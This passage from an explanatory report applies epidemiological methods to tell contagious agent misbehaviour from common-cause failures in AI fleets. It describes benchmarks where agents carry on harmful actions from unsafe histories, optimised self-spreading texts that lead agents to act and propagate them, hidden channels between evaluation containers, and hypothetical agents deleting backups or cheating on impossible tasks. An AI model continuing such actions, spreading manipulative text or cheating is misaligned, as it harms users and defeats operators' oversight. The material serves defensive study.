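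Reliability engineers distinguish these common-cause failures, such as a flood stopping both pumps, from cascading failures, such as one pump breaking and the other burning out under the extra load. The beta-factor is meant only for common-cause failures, so an estimate made by counting joint failures will be too high if some of them were cascades.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same 24-billion-parameter model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. The association weakened when the second agent was a different model. Copies may share blind spots, but the second agent may also have inherited errors from the first. Changing the model doesn't separate these explanations, because a different model may both have different blind spots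 and be less likely to accept the first agent's mistakes.

Among people, a shared channel can lead to shared errors even when a shared method does not. Beaumaster and Schrater analyzed 1,894 volunteer forecasters. Those with the same training had no more errors in common than those with different training. Pairs of teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Homophily could explain this, since the teams may not have formed at random.

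### How readily agents continue another's misbehavior

The adoption probability b is hard to measure in ordinary use because agents seldom misbehave when researchers need them to. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent addressed this with RogueHandoff-20, the 20-scenario test that produced the harm rates of 0–5% and 40–95% mentioned earlier. The scenarios include issuing refunds, releasing software and handling medical data. In each one, the agent has two tools for looking up the facts, including why the harmful action is forbidden. A third tool takes the harmful action, and a fourth completes the job safely.

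Wu and colleagues produced the unsafe histories with a version of the model Qwen that had lost much of its tendency to refuse. This model looked up the facts and issued the harmful command, and the researchers froze the history before the command ran. They gave the history to the agent under test as if it were its own earlier work, along with the instruction "Continue". A log outside the agent's control recorded whether the agent went on to do the harm. For comparison, the researchers also gave the same agents an ordinary task and, separately, a direct request to do the same harm.

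| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Two other services needed the pending command written as ordinary text. One, running a DeepSeek model, did harm in every case after an unsafe history and in 60% of cases after a direct request. The other, which a third party sold as GPT-5.5, did harm in 53% of cases after an unsafe history and in 21% after a direct request.

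The four models in the table rank in the same order for direct requests and for unsafe histories. A bad request sent to a whole fleet would be a common cause, and an unsafe history from another agent is an exposure. Four models are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if the same weakness in the weights leaves a model open to both.

Wu and colleagues also cut the histories to a quarter, half or three-quarters of their length. In all 60 cases, DeepSeek did no harm but also failed to complete the job safely, because it ran out of time or left the matter unresolved. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of 60 cases, all among the 22 in which the shortened history still ended with a complete command. A finished command may therefore be more persuasive than a long but unfinished argument, but this is only a plausible reading because the researchers didn't vary the two independently.

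The test has one case that suggests a model may be especially ready to follow its own copies. Qwen wrote the histories and was also among the models tested, and it had the highest rate of harm in the table after an unsafe history. But it also obeyed 90% of direct requests, so it may simply do what it's told, whoever is asking.

The benchmark doesn't provide all the numbers for the a, b, k model. Its 20 ordinary tasks are too few to measure a, since a model that failed none of them could still have an a as high as 13.9%. The benchmark also doesn't show an outbreak, because no agent had to find another agent or pass the behavior on to a third. Tencent's audit of hidden channels was a separate study. In the a, b, k model, b counts only adopters that go on to write something equally persuasive, so the benchmark's 40–95% could be well above the b of a real fleet.

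### Text that spreads itself

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would pass an idea on. The researchers used another language model to write persuasive texts, kept those that spread best, and had the model revise those over several rounds. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them began with instructions to promote an idea by sending messages. In another, agents met in pairs and forgot each conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only if an agent had saved it to a file.

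The best texts spread along these chains at a fairly steady rate from one link to the next. Agents that saved a text in their standing instructions, which they reread automatically every session, passed it on in 55% of later meetings. Agents that saved it in another file passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. An idea with probability p of spreading at each meeting needs more than 1/p meetings per agent to keep growing, which is the same condition as bk > 1, so at 55% two meetings per agent are enough.

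Susceptibility varied widely between models. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, Papadopoulos and colleagues developed texts that prompted agents to take specific actions, and these usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, deleting the text and warning the other agent even when the text was already in its instructions. In the coding project, harmful ideas spread among some models but not others, while harmless ones spread much more widely.

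When the researchers added a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions, the spread stopped almost entirely, and a further search found no texts that could get past the warning. In many cases the warned agent even persuaded its partner to remove the text. In terms of the model, the warning brought b close to zero. It would probably have much less effect on a, since a flawed instruction from the operator doesn't look like a self-spreading idea.

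These conditions favored spreading, since most of the agents had little else to do. Agents with tasks often got distracted and didn't pass the idea on. The same search method found no text that spread successfully through posts on a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts but no evidence of great success.

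Identical weights make b much the same across a whole fleet, but the differences between models suggest that they don't always raise it. A fleet of Sonnet 4.6 might stop an idea at once, while a fleet of Haiku 4.5 might spread it everywhere. A mixed fleet falls in between. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example ran on a model that ignores the notes. Each case would cause an average of 0.9 more instead of 1.8, and five starting points would lead to a few dozen cases instead of 735.

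### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

The share of an outbreak due to the weights can overlap with the share due to exposure, as the shares due to the noon change and the notes did in the earlier example. A well-known medical case is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder. Children who have it can suffer brain damage if they eat ordinary amounts of phenylalanine, which is found in most protein. The damage requires both the genes and the phenylalanine, so all of it is due to each.

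The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman generalized this in 1976. In his account, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together produce an outcome, and each condition is a component cause. Removing any one component prevents every case that needed it. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and these can share components.

In the fleet of 1,000, one sufficient cause consists of susceptible weights, exposure to a persuasive note, and some bad luck in how the model samples its output. It accounts for 730 cases. Another consists of the same weights and rarer bad luck in sampling, without exposure, and accounts for the other 5. If the operator had used a model that never misbehaves in these conditions, there would have been no cases, so the weights' share is 100%. If no instance could have read another's notes, there would have been 5 cases, so exposure's share is 730 out of 735, or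 99%. These two shares add up to 199%. Permission to delete files was also necessary in every case, so including its share brings the total to 299%.

The weights contributed to all of the failures, but that doesn't make this a common-cause failure, because 730 of these agents would have behaved well if nobody had written them a note.

Each component's share also depends on what would have replaced it. If the outbreak had happened in a fleet of Haiku 4.5, using Sonnet 4.6 instead might have prevented nearly all of it, while using GPT-5.4 instead might have made hardly any difference. A claim that the weights caused the outbreak is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which model they are being compared with.

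## What can the timing of failures show?

A flawed update should make agents fail soon after they receive it. If a note from one agent leads another to misbehave, and a note from the second leads a third to do the same, the failures should come one after another, with a delay at each step. Epidemiologists look for such patterns in an epidemic curve, a chart of how many people fell ill in each hour, day or week. An operator can draw the same kind of chart of when agents misbehaved.

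### Three standard shapes

CDC's *Introduction to Epidemiology*, a training manual from the US public health agency, describes three main patterns in the timing of cases. In a point-source outbreak, everyone is exposed to the cause at about the same time. The cases differ only in their incubation period, the time from exposure to the first symptoms, so the number of new cases rises steeply and falls more slowly. For example, 93 people caught typhoid from spaghetti at a church dinner in Hanford, California, on March 17, 1914. They fell ill 3 to 29 days later, most often after 6 days, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods*.

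A common source that exposes people over days or weeks tends to flatten the peak in cases into a plateau. When contaminated peanut butter spread Salmonella across the United States in 2008, CDC's curve of cases rose gradually and leveled off between mid-October and mid-December.

In a propagated outbreak, people infect one another. The textbook curve of new cases is a series of progressively taller peaks, one incubation period apart. A measles outbreak in Aberdeen, South Dakota, in 1970–71 had peaks about 11 days apart, but the CDC warns that few outbreaks follow the pattern so neatly. In South Korea in 2015, one traveler brought in MERS, a viral respiratory disease that then spread mainly within hospitals. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, studied 135 of the cases, all with known dates. One person fell ill on May 11, another 27 people between May 17 and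 May 27, and 107 more from May 28 to mid-June.

An outbreak can also begin with a common source and continue from person to person. Shigella, a gut infection, struck a group of 3,000 women at a music festival in 1988, and those who took it home passed it to others over the next few weeks. The same pattern appears in the earlier example, where three copies respond to a noon change and seven more follow those copies' notes.

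The cholera outbreak around London's Broad Street in 1854 had a common source but fits none of the shapes well. The physician John Snow traced it to a water pump in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855). He counted 143 fatal attacks that began on September 1, 116 on September 2, 54 on September 3, and only 12 on September 8, the day the authorities removed the pump's handle. Snow wrote that the attacks had already fallen too far for anyone to tell whether the water was still dangerous, though popular accounts credit the removal with ending the outbreak.

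The pump remained a source of infection for at least a few days, since a woman who fetched water from it on September 3 fell ill on September 5. Yet the curve has a sharp peak and no plateau. The contamination may have faded, and more than three-quarters of the people in the worst streets had fled within six days. Deletions may likewise dwindle after a fix because few copies have backups left to delete, so an operator who sees a decline should check how many still had them.

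### Dating an exposure

An agent's incubation period is the time from trigger to act, such as from reading a new instruction to deleting a directory. The generation interval is the time from agent A's act to the act it causes in agent B. It includes the time A takes to write its note, the wait until B opens it, and B's incubation period. If agents act within a minute of reading a note but check the notes file once an hour, most of the generation interval is waiting.

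An investigator who knows a disease's incubation period can count back from the epidemic curve to estimate when people were exposed. CDC gives the example of a hepatitis A outbreak at a Massachusetts sandwich shop in 2001. Hepatitis A takes about a month on average, and at least 15 days, to appear. Cases peaked in the week of November 4, and counting back the average month gives early October. The first case came in the week of October 28, and counting back the minimum of about two weeks gives the week of October 14. A restaurant worker with hepatitis A turned out to have been working and shedding the virus during that period.

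The epidemiologist Philip Sartwell found a way to date an exposure without knowing the disease's usual incubation period. In 1950 he noticed that the incubation periods of many diseases are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median and a dispersion factor describe such a distribution. *Incubation periods of viral gastroenteritis* explains that about two-thirds of cases fall between the median divided by the dispersion factor and the median multiplied by it. With a median of 20 minutes and a dispersion factor of 1.6, the range is 12.5 to 32 minutes.

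Let x be the unknown time from the exposure to the median case. Choose one case from the early part of the list and one the same number of places from the end. Suppose that they come a before the median and b after it. On a logarithmic scale, the two are equally far from the median, so:

x / (x − a) = (x + b) / x

x = ab / (b − a)

The more lopsided the curve, the more recent the exposure. If the curve is symmetrical, a equals b and the formula gives no answer.

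*Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases* (Nishiura, 2007) gives the usual explanation for why incubation periods follow a log-normal distribution, which is that microbes multiply exponentially until they reach a level that causes symptoms, and their growth rate varies from patient to patient. A Japanese study found the log-normal acceptable for 61 of 86 outbreaks. Nishiura cautions that other distributions can fit as well, and that the log-normal fits slow diseases such as AIDS poorly. The explanation doesn't carry over to an AI agent that has read a bad instruction, because nothing multiplies inside it, so an operator would need to measure the delays between instruction and failure in test runs before relying on the formula.

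### One set of timestamps under two explanations

Suppose the operator changes the instructions at noon, and ten copies delete their backups at these times:

12:09, 12:12, 12:15, 12:17, 12:19, 12:21, 12:24, 12:27, 12:33, 12:43

If the new instructions caused all ten deletions, the formula should give an exposure time near noon. The median deletion time is 12:20. The second deletion came 8 minutes before the median and the second-to-last came 13 minutes after it, so x is 8 × 13 / (13 − 8), or about 21 minutes. This puts the exposure at 11:59, one minute from the expected time.

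Suppose that the instructions were harmless. The first copy deleted its backups for reasons of its own and immediately posted a note, which the other nine read at once. The median time of those nine deletions is 12:21. The second of them came 6 minutes before the median and the second-to-last came 12 minutes after it, so x is 6 × 12 / 6, or 12 minutes. That puts the exposure at 12:09, when the first copy acted.

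*Counting the dead to determine the source and transmission* uses the fit to a log-normal curve to determine what type of outbreak killed oysters infected with a herpesvirus. In a fleet of AI instances, a good fit would not distinguish contagion from a common cause. The formula assumes only that the exposure was brief, so failures could fit the curve whether the source was an engineer or another agent.

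The estimate is also fragile with so few cases. If the deletion at 12:33 had happened at 12:31, the estimated time of the common cause would have moved from 11:59 to 11:51, and an investigator might have looked for the wrong event.

The two explanations require different delays. Copies would typically take about 20 minutes to act on the instructions, or about 12 to act on the note. An operator can measure both delays on fresh copies. If no copy acts within five minutes of reading such a note, the note posted at 12:09 can't have caused the deletion at 12:12. Timing is often more useful for ruling out a particular link than for establishing one.

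### The reproduction number and the Hawkes process

The copies might also have influenced one another in a chain, with each new deletion making further ones more likely. The Hawkes process is a standard model of such chains. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks, and economists use it for trades that prompt other trades. The expected rate of new events at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ n h(t − tᵢ)

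Here μ is the background rate, at which events happen spontaneously, and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The function h is the distribution of the generation interval, which describes how an event's influence is spread over the time that follows. A common choice is h(u) = βe^(−βu). With this choice, the influence is strongest right after the event and then fades, and the average generation interval is 1/β.

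The branching ratio n is the average number of further events that each event directly causes. It corresponds to the reproduction number bk in the earlier model of 1,000 agents, and 1 is again the threshold for sustained growth, as in the early spread of a computer worm. If n stays below 1, earlier events cause a fraction n of all events in the long run.

The model gives the probability that any particular event caused another. For the deletion at 12:15, we can assume a background rate of 0.01 deletions per minute, a branching ratio of 0.9 and an average generation interval of 10 minutes. The background then contributes 0.01 to the rate at 12:15, the deletion at 12:09 contributes 0.049, and the deletion at 12:12 contributes 0.067. The probability that the 12:15 deletion was spontaneous is therefore 0.01 divided by the total of 0.126, or 8%. The remaining 92% is split between the two earlier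 deletions.

But suppose the noon change had raised the background rate to 0.25 per minute. The same calculation then gives a 68% probability that the deletion was "spontaneous", which here means that it resulted directly from the new instructions. The timestamps haven't changed, so the answer depends mainly on the background rate the investigator assumed.

The estimate of n also depends on the generation interval. If h fades exponentially and activity grows at rate γ, n = 1 + γ/β. If deletions double every 10 minutes, n is about 1.7 with an average generation interval of 10 minutes and about 3.1 with an average interval of 30 minutes. If contagion causes the growth, n must be above 1, but an investigator who doesn't know the generation interval can't tell how far above.

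A single estimate for a whole incident can hide its most important change. For the Korean MERS outbreak, Sornette found that a constant branching ratio would be 1.77, which suggests an outbreak still out of control. When the ratio could vary, the estimate for the first patient was about 27 infections, close to the 26 found by contact tracers. The estimate was about 3.9 infections for each person who fell ill from May 17 to 27, and almost zero for those who fell ill later. That last estimate is probably a little too low, but contact tracing also gave a ratio far below 1.

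Transmission had therefore collapsed among people who fell ill from May 28 on, yet daily cases kept rising until June 1. Those cases were mostly people infected earlier, who fell ill about 12 days after the person who infected them. A standard running estimate of the reproduction number, which dates infections by when the newly infected person falls ill, didn't drop below 1 until June 13. An operator who blocks a notes file at 2:00 could likewise see deletions continue for a full generation interval, and might wrongly conclude that the notes had nothing to do with the deletions.

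Detecting contagion in this way takes a lot of data, far more than ten deletions. Sornette simulated records, typically of several hundred events, in which the branching ratio rose from 0.65 to 1.35 for a while and then fell back. The method found the contagious episode in 79% of them when given the correct generation interval and in 65% when the interval also had to be estimated. For a branching ratio of only 1.05, even a 50% chance of detection would require about 2,000 events during the episode.

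### Hidden contagion and false waves

If hundreds of agents read one agent's post within a few minutes and copy what it recommends, the curve has a single sharp peak. This is contagion from the writer to each reader, even though the curve looks like that of a point source. The Hanford dinner also produced a textbook point-source curve, and its source was an infected person, the woman who cooked the spaghetti, who carried typhoid without symptoms. Similarly, the first MERS patient infected many people directly rather than through a chain.

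The opposite mistake is to infer contagion from failures that only follow a schedule. Suppose a scheduler starts 50 agents at the top of every hour and gives them all an impossible task, and they typically give up and cheat after about 20 minutes. Cheating will peak at 1:20, 2:20 and 3:20, as if it were passing from agent to agent with a generation interval of an hour. Equal time budgets can also make failures cluster. If every agent has 30 minutes, many may start cutting corners in the last few. A gradual release is even more misleading. If a company sends a flawed update to 1% of its agents, then 10%, then all of them, each peak in failures will be taller than the last, even without contagion.

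An investigator can redraw the curve to show how long after starting, or after getting the update, each agent misbehaved. If the separate waves merge into one peak, the timetable is a likely explanation, but agents that read the notes file at a fixed point in every run would also produce that peak. To tell the two apart, the investigator can compare batches. If the agents that started at 1:00, when the notes file was empty, cheated as often as those that started at 3:00, when it was full of advice on cheating, the notes probably made little difference.

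A schedule can affect the timing of real contagion. If the notes file synchronizes across machines once an hour, each wave of readers will act shortly after a synchronization. The schedule sets the spacing of the waves, but the notes still cause them, so the waves would stop if nobody wrote notes.

### A background rate that changes

Agents do more on weekday afternoons than at night, and some days bring more hard tasks than others. Failures will cluster at busy or difficult times even if every agent acts independently. A Hawkes process with a constant background rate can account for clusters only through contagion, so fitting one to these failures will make them look as if they cause one another.

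The resulting error can be large. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) disputed a claim that financial markets had run for years with a branching ratio near 1. They generated artificial price changes that were independent of one another, so the true ratio was zero. Only the average rate for each day was realistic, matching that day's actual trading. When they fitted a Hawkes process to two months of these data at a time, the estimated ratio was around 1 for most of the period from 1998 to 2012. A standard check of how well the model fitted the data did not reveal the error.

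Smaller variations in the background rate can also inflate the estimated ratio. When Filimonov and Sornette joined two stretches of data that each had a true ratio of 0.5 but had background rates that differed by 40%, the estimate was 0.9. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) also warns against assuming a constant background rate.

The obvious remedy is to let the background rate vary. For one set of financial data, *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found that the background rate had to be able to change within a few tens of minutes, and that a smoother curve still exaggerated contagion. But a background rate flexible enough to follow every short-term rise in events will also count real contagion as background. In one of Sornette's simulations of a contagious burst, a flexible background estimate rose to six times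 the true level during the burst, and the estimated branching ratio went above 1 in only 49% of the records.

Sornette had more success by testing the two explanations against each other. The method used a statistical criterion to choose among four models, one each for a temporary rise in the branching ratio, in the background rate, in both, and in neither. When the true cause was a fivefold surge from outside, the method wrongly detected an episode with a branching ratio above 1 in only 0.5% of records. It correctly detected 71% of the contagious episodes and misattributed 12.5% of them to an outside surge.

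These good results depend on knowing the generation interval. In a related test without the competing explanation, assuming an interval twice as long as the true one raised false alarms during an outside surge from 4% to 34%. The longer interval let the model connect events to unrelated earlier ones. An operator can often do better than a trader at the other half of the problem, because the fleet's own records show how many agents were running each minute and when the instructions changed. A curve of failures per running agent is much safer to use than a curve of failures alone.

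### Unreliable clocks

Timestamps often record when a message reached a database rather than when the event happened. Filimonov and Sornette found that stock exchange data arrived in bundles, and that in earlier years the recorded times could be off by as much as three seconds. To see the effect, they simulated independent events at an average of seven per second, grouped them into one-second bundles, and spread each bundle over a single millisecond, as an analyst might do if they took the millisecond timestamps at face value. The estimated branching ratio was about 0.86, although the true value was zero. An agent that uploads its log once a minute could produce the same false sign of contagion. One remedy is to use only the clock's actual precision, even if that means treating all events within a minute as simultaneous.

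Clock errors can also make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose A deletes its backups at 12:09 and B follows at 12:12, but B's clock runs five minutes slow. The log records B's deletion at 12:07, so B appears to have started the outbreak. This can happen whenever the difference between two clocks is larger than the time between two acts, and agents may act only seconds apart.

A sequence number avoids some of these problems. The exchange gave each bundle of messages a number that increased through the day, and Filimonov and Sornette used these numbers to measure how unreliable the timestamps were. The server that holds a shared notes file can similarly number every read and write in the order it handles them. If B's last read has a lower number than A's first write, B can't have got the idea from A's note in that file, even if the timestamps are wrong.

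## What can the record of who was in contact with whom show?

Misbehavior that spreads by contagion should follow the channels between agents, while misbehavior from a common cause should appear wherever the trigger was present, whether or not the agents there could reach one another.

Suppose the software company runs four groups of ten copies. Two groups got new instructions at noon, and two kept the old ones. In each pair, one group has a shared notes file and the other doesn't. If backups disappear in both groups with the new instructions, the instructions are the likely cause. If backups disappear in both groups with a notes file, the notes probably spread the deletions. If they disappear only in the group with both, the instructions may have led one or two copies to delete their backups, and the rest may have done the same after reading their notes.

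Real fleets seldom divide so neatly, because agents that share a channel usually share other things too. Households pose the same problem. In the 1950s, a disease of the nervous system appeared along the coast around Minamata, Japan, sometimes affecting several members of a family. An infection could produce that pattern, but families also eat the same meals, and the cause turned out to be mercury in the fish. An early investigation, *A Central Nervous System Disease of Unknown Cause*, had already concluded that a chain of infection was highly unlikely, because the gaps between cases in the same household ranged from 6 days to 17 months and the cases didn't gradually spread from one area to another.

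### Attack rates among exposed and unexposed agents

Epidemiologists measure spread within households by the secondary attack rate, the fraction of the people living with a first case who then fall ill. *Estimating and interpreting secondary attack risk* (Sharker and Kenah, 2021) traces the idea to Charles Chapin's work on diphtheria and scarlet fever in 1903. *Variability in Intrahousehold Transmission of Ebola Virus* counted 201 secondary cases among 827 exposed household members, a rate of 24%. The sample overrepresented households with survivors, which tend to have had more cases, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 18%. An operator who investigates only the fleets with conspicuous incidents will likewise overestimate spread.

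A high attack rate is evidence of contagion only if unexposed people have a lower one. *Household transmission of invasive group A Streptococcus infections in England* found 4,520 cases per 100,000 person-years among household contacts in the month after exposure, compared with 2.34 in the general population. Some of those contacts fell ill within a day of the first case, so both patients may have caught the infection from someone else. With those contacts excluded, the rate was still about 1,290 times that in the general population. Shared living conditions are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

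Differences between agents will usually be smaller, so the comparison has to be more careful. Suppose 200 agents read a note from an agent that cheated, 400 didn't, and the operator knows which tasks were impossible:

| Task | Agents that read the note | Agents that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 112 of 160 cheated (70%) | 20 of 40 cheated (50%) |
| Possible | 4 of 40 cheated (10%) | 18 of 360 cheated (5%) |
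| All tasks | 116 of 200 cheated (58%) | 38 of 400 cheated (9.5%) |

Overall, readers cheated about six times as often as non-readers, but most readers had impossible tasks. If they had cheated at the same rate as non-readers with the same kind of task, 82 of them would have cheated. The note therefore accounts for about 34 of the 116 cases of cheating among readers, assuming that readers were otherwise similar to non-readers. An agent should also count as unexposed until it reads the note, or the operator will blame the note for earlier cheating.

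The simple attack rate also counts every later case as caused by the first. Suppose a note from A, or from any agent that follows A, has a 60% chance of persuading each reader. If B and C both read A's note and each other's, B has a 60% chance of following A directly and a further 14% chance of resisting A but following C. The attack rate is then 74%, although each note persuades only 60% of its readers. Sharker and Kenah found a similar error when they analyzed data on the 2009 flu pandemic from 58 Los Angeles households. The simple method gave an attack rate of 10.1%, while a model that allowed for several rounds of infection gave 7.6%.

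People can also catch a disease outside the home. In *Estimating the household secondary attack rate and serial interval of COVID-19*, the estimated household rate tended to be higher in months with more first cases (the correlation was 0.72, or 0.50 after adjusting for infections from elsewhere). Some flu models estimate the risks inside and outside the household separately, as *Fine-scale family structure shapes influenza transmission risk in households* explains. For agents, the outside risk includes spontaneous onset and any common cause, and the unexposed agents provide an estimate of it.

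All these rates are less certain than the number of agents suggests because, as Ogburn points out, correlated outcomes give less information than the same number of independent ones. If agents work in groups of ten, and the outcomes of any two in a group have a correlation of 0.5, 600 agents give only about as much information as 109 independent ones. In the Los Angeles data, allowing for correlation within households widened the 95% confidence interval for the simple estimate from 6.7–14.4% to 5.2–18.9%.

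### Matched samples

Dividing agents by task is easy, but dividing them by dozens of characteristics at once leaves almost none in each group. Matched-sample estimation solves this by combining the characteristics into one number, the probability of exposure. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, applied it to the instant messenger users mentioned earlier. They used data on 27.4 million people to test whether friends influenced one another to adopt Yahoo! Go, a mobile phone service.

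The researchers first used the 46 recorded characteristics, such as location and the kinds of web pages a person viewed, to estimate how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted the service. They then paired each user who had such a friend with one who was about equally likely to have one but didn't. They discarded pairs whose probabilities were too far apart and compared how many people in each group adopted the service. Because friendships and habits change, they repeated the procedure over successive periods.

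In the first two-week comparison, users with an adopter friend were about 9 times as likely to adopt as users chosen at random, but only about 3 times as likely as the users matched to them. For users with four or more adopter friends, comparing them with random users gave an estimate seven times as high as comparing them with matched users.

The error was worst soon after the launch, because early adopters were especially similar to their adopter friends. An operator looking into the first few failures in a fleet may face the same difficulty. In the random comparison, each additional adopter friend also seemed to matter more than the last, but with matching, each one mattered about the same or less. The difference arose because people with many adopter friends resembled those friends more closely. A steep rise in misbehavior with the number of misbehaving contacts therefore isn't good evidence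 of peer pressure.

Aral and colleagues used the same reasoning as in the cheating example to estimate how many people would have adopted the service anyway. If N users with adopter friends adopted the service, and the matched groups contained n₁ adopters with such friends and n₀ without, the estimate is N × n₀/n₁. By this estimate, influence could explain at most 49.8% of the adoptions. They called this an upper bound because friends might also have seen the same advertisements or been alike in ways that nobody recorded, the latent homophily that Shalizi and Thomas warned about. The true share could still be higher, because the characteristics used for matching included recent behavior that friends might already have changed.

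Matching works best when only luck determines which agents were exposed. Suppose two agents with the same task and model version both open the notes file as soon as they start. One starts at 2:04 and the other at 2:06, and the cheating note appears at 2:05, so only the second sees it. These agents make a much better pair than two agents where one chose to open the file and the other didn't.

### Shuffled times and reversed links

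Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian, in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks* (2008), proposed two tests that need no list of characteristics. Both begin by measuring how an agent's chance p of acting in the next time step depends on a, the number of its contacts that have already acted:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α ln(a + 1) + β

The constant β sets the base rate, and α measures the correlation. If α is zero, contacts make no difference to the prediction. For the shuffle test, the investigator keeps the network and the list of agents that acted, but randomly reassigns the times they acted and estimates α again. A large change in α suggests influence, and little or no change suggests that the correlation has another source.

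For example, suppose ten agents form a chain in which each reads only the previous agent's notes, and misbehavior passes from the first to the last. Before shuffling, each of the other nine agents misbehaves after the agent whose notes it reads. After shuffling, each has only a 50% chance of doing so, and α changes. If impossible tasks had instead made all ten misbehave in random order, shuffling that order would change little.

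The test assumes that without influence, every agent's time is an independent draw from the same distribution. It allows contacts to be alike in whether they act, but not in when. In the Yahoo data, Aral and colleagues found that friends were 100–500% more likely to adopt within two days of each other than shuffled times would predict. But friends who adopted at about the same time were also more alike in their recorded characteristics, and this similarity explained a good deal of the clustering. A scheduler that starts linked agents together would likewise make a common cause look like influence. Shuffling times only among agents that started together, with the same task, removes this problem.

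The edge-reversal test instead reverses the direction of every link and estimates α again. A large change suggests influence. This is the asymmetry argument from the obesity dispute, and it has the same weakness. An operator can tell the direction of a link better than a sociologist can, because access logs show who read whose notes. But if agents write notes only after misbehaving, the writer always acts before anyone reads the note, so the two directions can differ even if the notes have no influence. One-way access rights are a better basis for the test because they exist before anyone misbehaves.

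Anagnostopoulos and colleagues examined 1,700 of the tags that users attach to photos on the sharing site Flickr. Users were more likely to adopt almost any tag if their contacts had used it, but neither test changed α much, so influence was probably not the main reason. Misspellings were a slight exception. Reversing the links made almost no difference for "graffiti", a small difference for "grafitti" and a larger one for "graffitti". Many people would think of the correct word by themselves, but someone using a rare misspelling is more likely to have seen it somewhere.

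Both tests performed well in simulations that contained either influence or another source of correlation. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues did not establish how well the tests work when both are present, which they considered the usual case. The tests also do not measure how strong the influence is.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which contagion is impossible, so any apparent effect must have another explanation. The study that found height "spreading" between teenagers used height as a negative control because friends can't make each other taller.

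Agents with no channel between them can also serve as a comparison. Suppose a company runs two isolated fleets with the same tasks and schedule. An investigator can pair each agent in one fleet with an agent in the other, treat the pair as if they had been in contact, and rerun the analysis that suggested contagion. If an agent's risk of misbehaving triples when a real contact misbehaves, but doubles when an imaginary contact does, much of the apparent contagion comes from the tasks or the schedule.

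An investigator can also keep the real contacts but replace the outcome with one that couldn't have spread through them, such as the agents' behavior before exposure. If the agents that later read the cheating note were already trying to open forbidden files three times as often as the others, the note can't explain that difference. Those agents were probably more likely to cheat to begin with.

A control is useful only if it shares the suspected bias. Hardware crashes can't spread through a notes file, but they don't depend on whether a task is impossible either. So finding that agents in contact don't tend to crash together wouldn't show that their tasks were comparable.

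Wu and colleagues used simple controls when they tested whether data could pass between two environments. The receiver could not read the data before the sender made it available, or when the researchers disconnected the receiver's network. Because the data was also newly created, these failures showed that the receiver had not had a copy all along.

But a negative control can mislead an investigator who wrongly assumes that two fleets are isolated. Real contagion between them will look like a flaw in the analysis, and the investigator may dismiss the contagion within each fleet too.

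### Channels missing from the map

An operator's map of channels is usually incomplete, because agents with separate tasks and conversations may still share a network, a workspace or an account.

Wu and colleagues looked for such connections in 14 ways of deploying agents for evaluations by examining public code and documentation and running five tests. In mini-SWE-agent, as described earlier, two containers (isolated environments for running software) could exchange data by default. In Harbor, another system for running agents, the standard template gave each project its own network, and the same kind of direct read failed. Knowing only that the agents ran in separate containers therefore wasn't enough to tell which system allowed contact.

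Shared accounts and workspaces were other potential channels, separate from the network. Some web-browsing agents used shared accounts on the same test sites, where one agent might see another's changes. Anything left there after a run could also connect agents that ran at different times. In one scoring system, two attempts at the same task saved their results under different names but shared a workspace, so one could overwrite the other's files. Another benchmark, however, created fresh data for each trial.

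Wu and colleagues chose the deployments deliberately and used no AI models in the tests, so the audit can't show how common such channels are or how often agents find them.

If the record leaves out a channel, contagion through that channel looks like independent onset. Suppose 100 copies have access to a note that recommends deleting backups. 40 copies are logged as opening it, and 24 of them delete their backups, a rate of 60%. Another 40 get the same text from a cache that nobody monitors, and 24 of them also delete their backups. The remaining 20 never see the text, and one of them deletes its backups, a rate of 5%. An operator who relies on the log counts 60 unexposed copies with 25 deletions, a rate of 42%. The note then appears to raise the risk from 42% to 60%, when it raised it from 5% to 60%. The 24 deletions that followed exposure through the cache look spontaneous.

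Household studies have a similar problem with undetected cases. Of the 37 secondary cases in the Los Angeles flu data, 11 came too late for any known case in the household to have caused them, assuming people stay infectious for six days. Sharker and Kenah conclude that these people caught the flu either outside the household or through someone whose infection went undetected. Undetected infections are quite plausible, because the study looked for people with a fever, and in experiments with volunteers only about 37% of infections caused a fever high enough to count. An agent can likewise pass on a note without following it, so a list of misbehaving agents may omit some that spread the note.

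The best way to find channels missing from the record is to test for them before an incident. An operator can place a unique, harmless text in one agent's environment and check whether another agent can read it. Wu and colleagues recommend testing both successive and simultaneous runs. After an incident, unexplained cases may suggest where to look. If most of the supposedly unexposed agents that misbehaved used the same cache, the cache might have carried the note, although it might also just serve agents with harder tasks.

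### Agents that seek contact because they are failing

Even a perfect record of contacts can mislead if agents search for one another's notes because they are already inclined to cheat. This is a form of homophily, in which the inclination to cheat leads to the contact.

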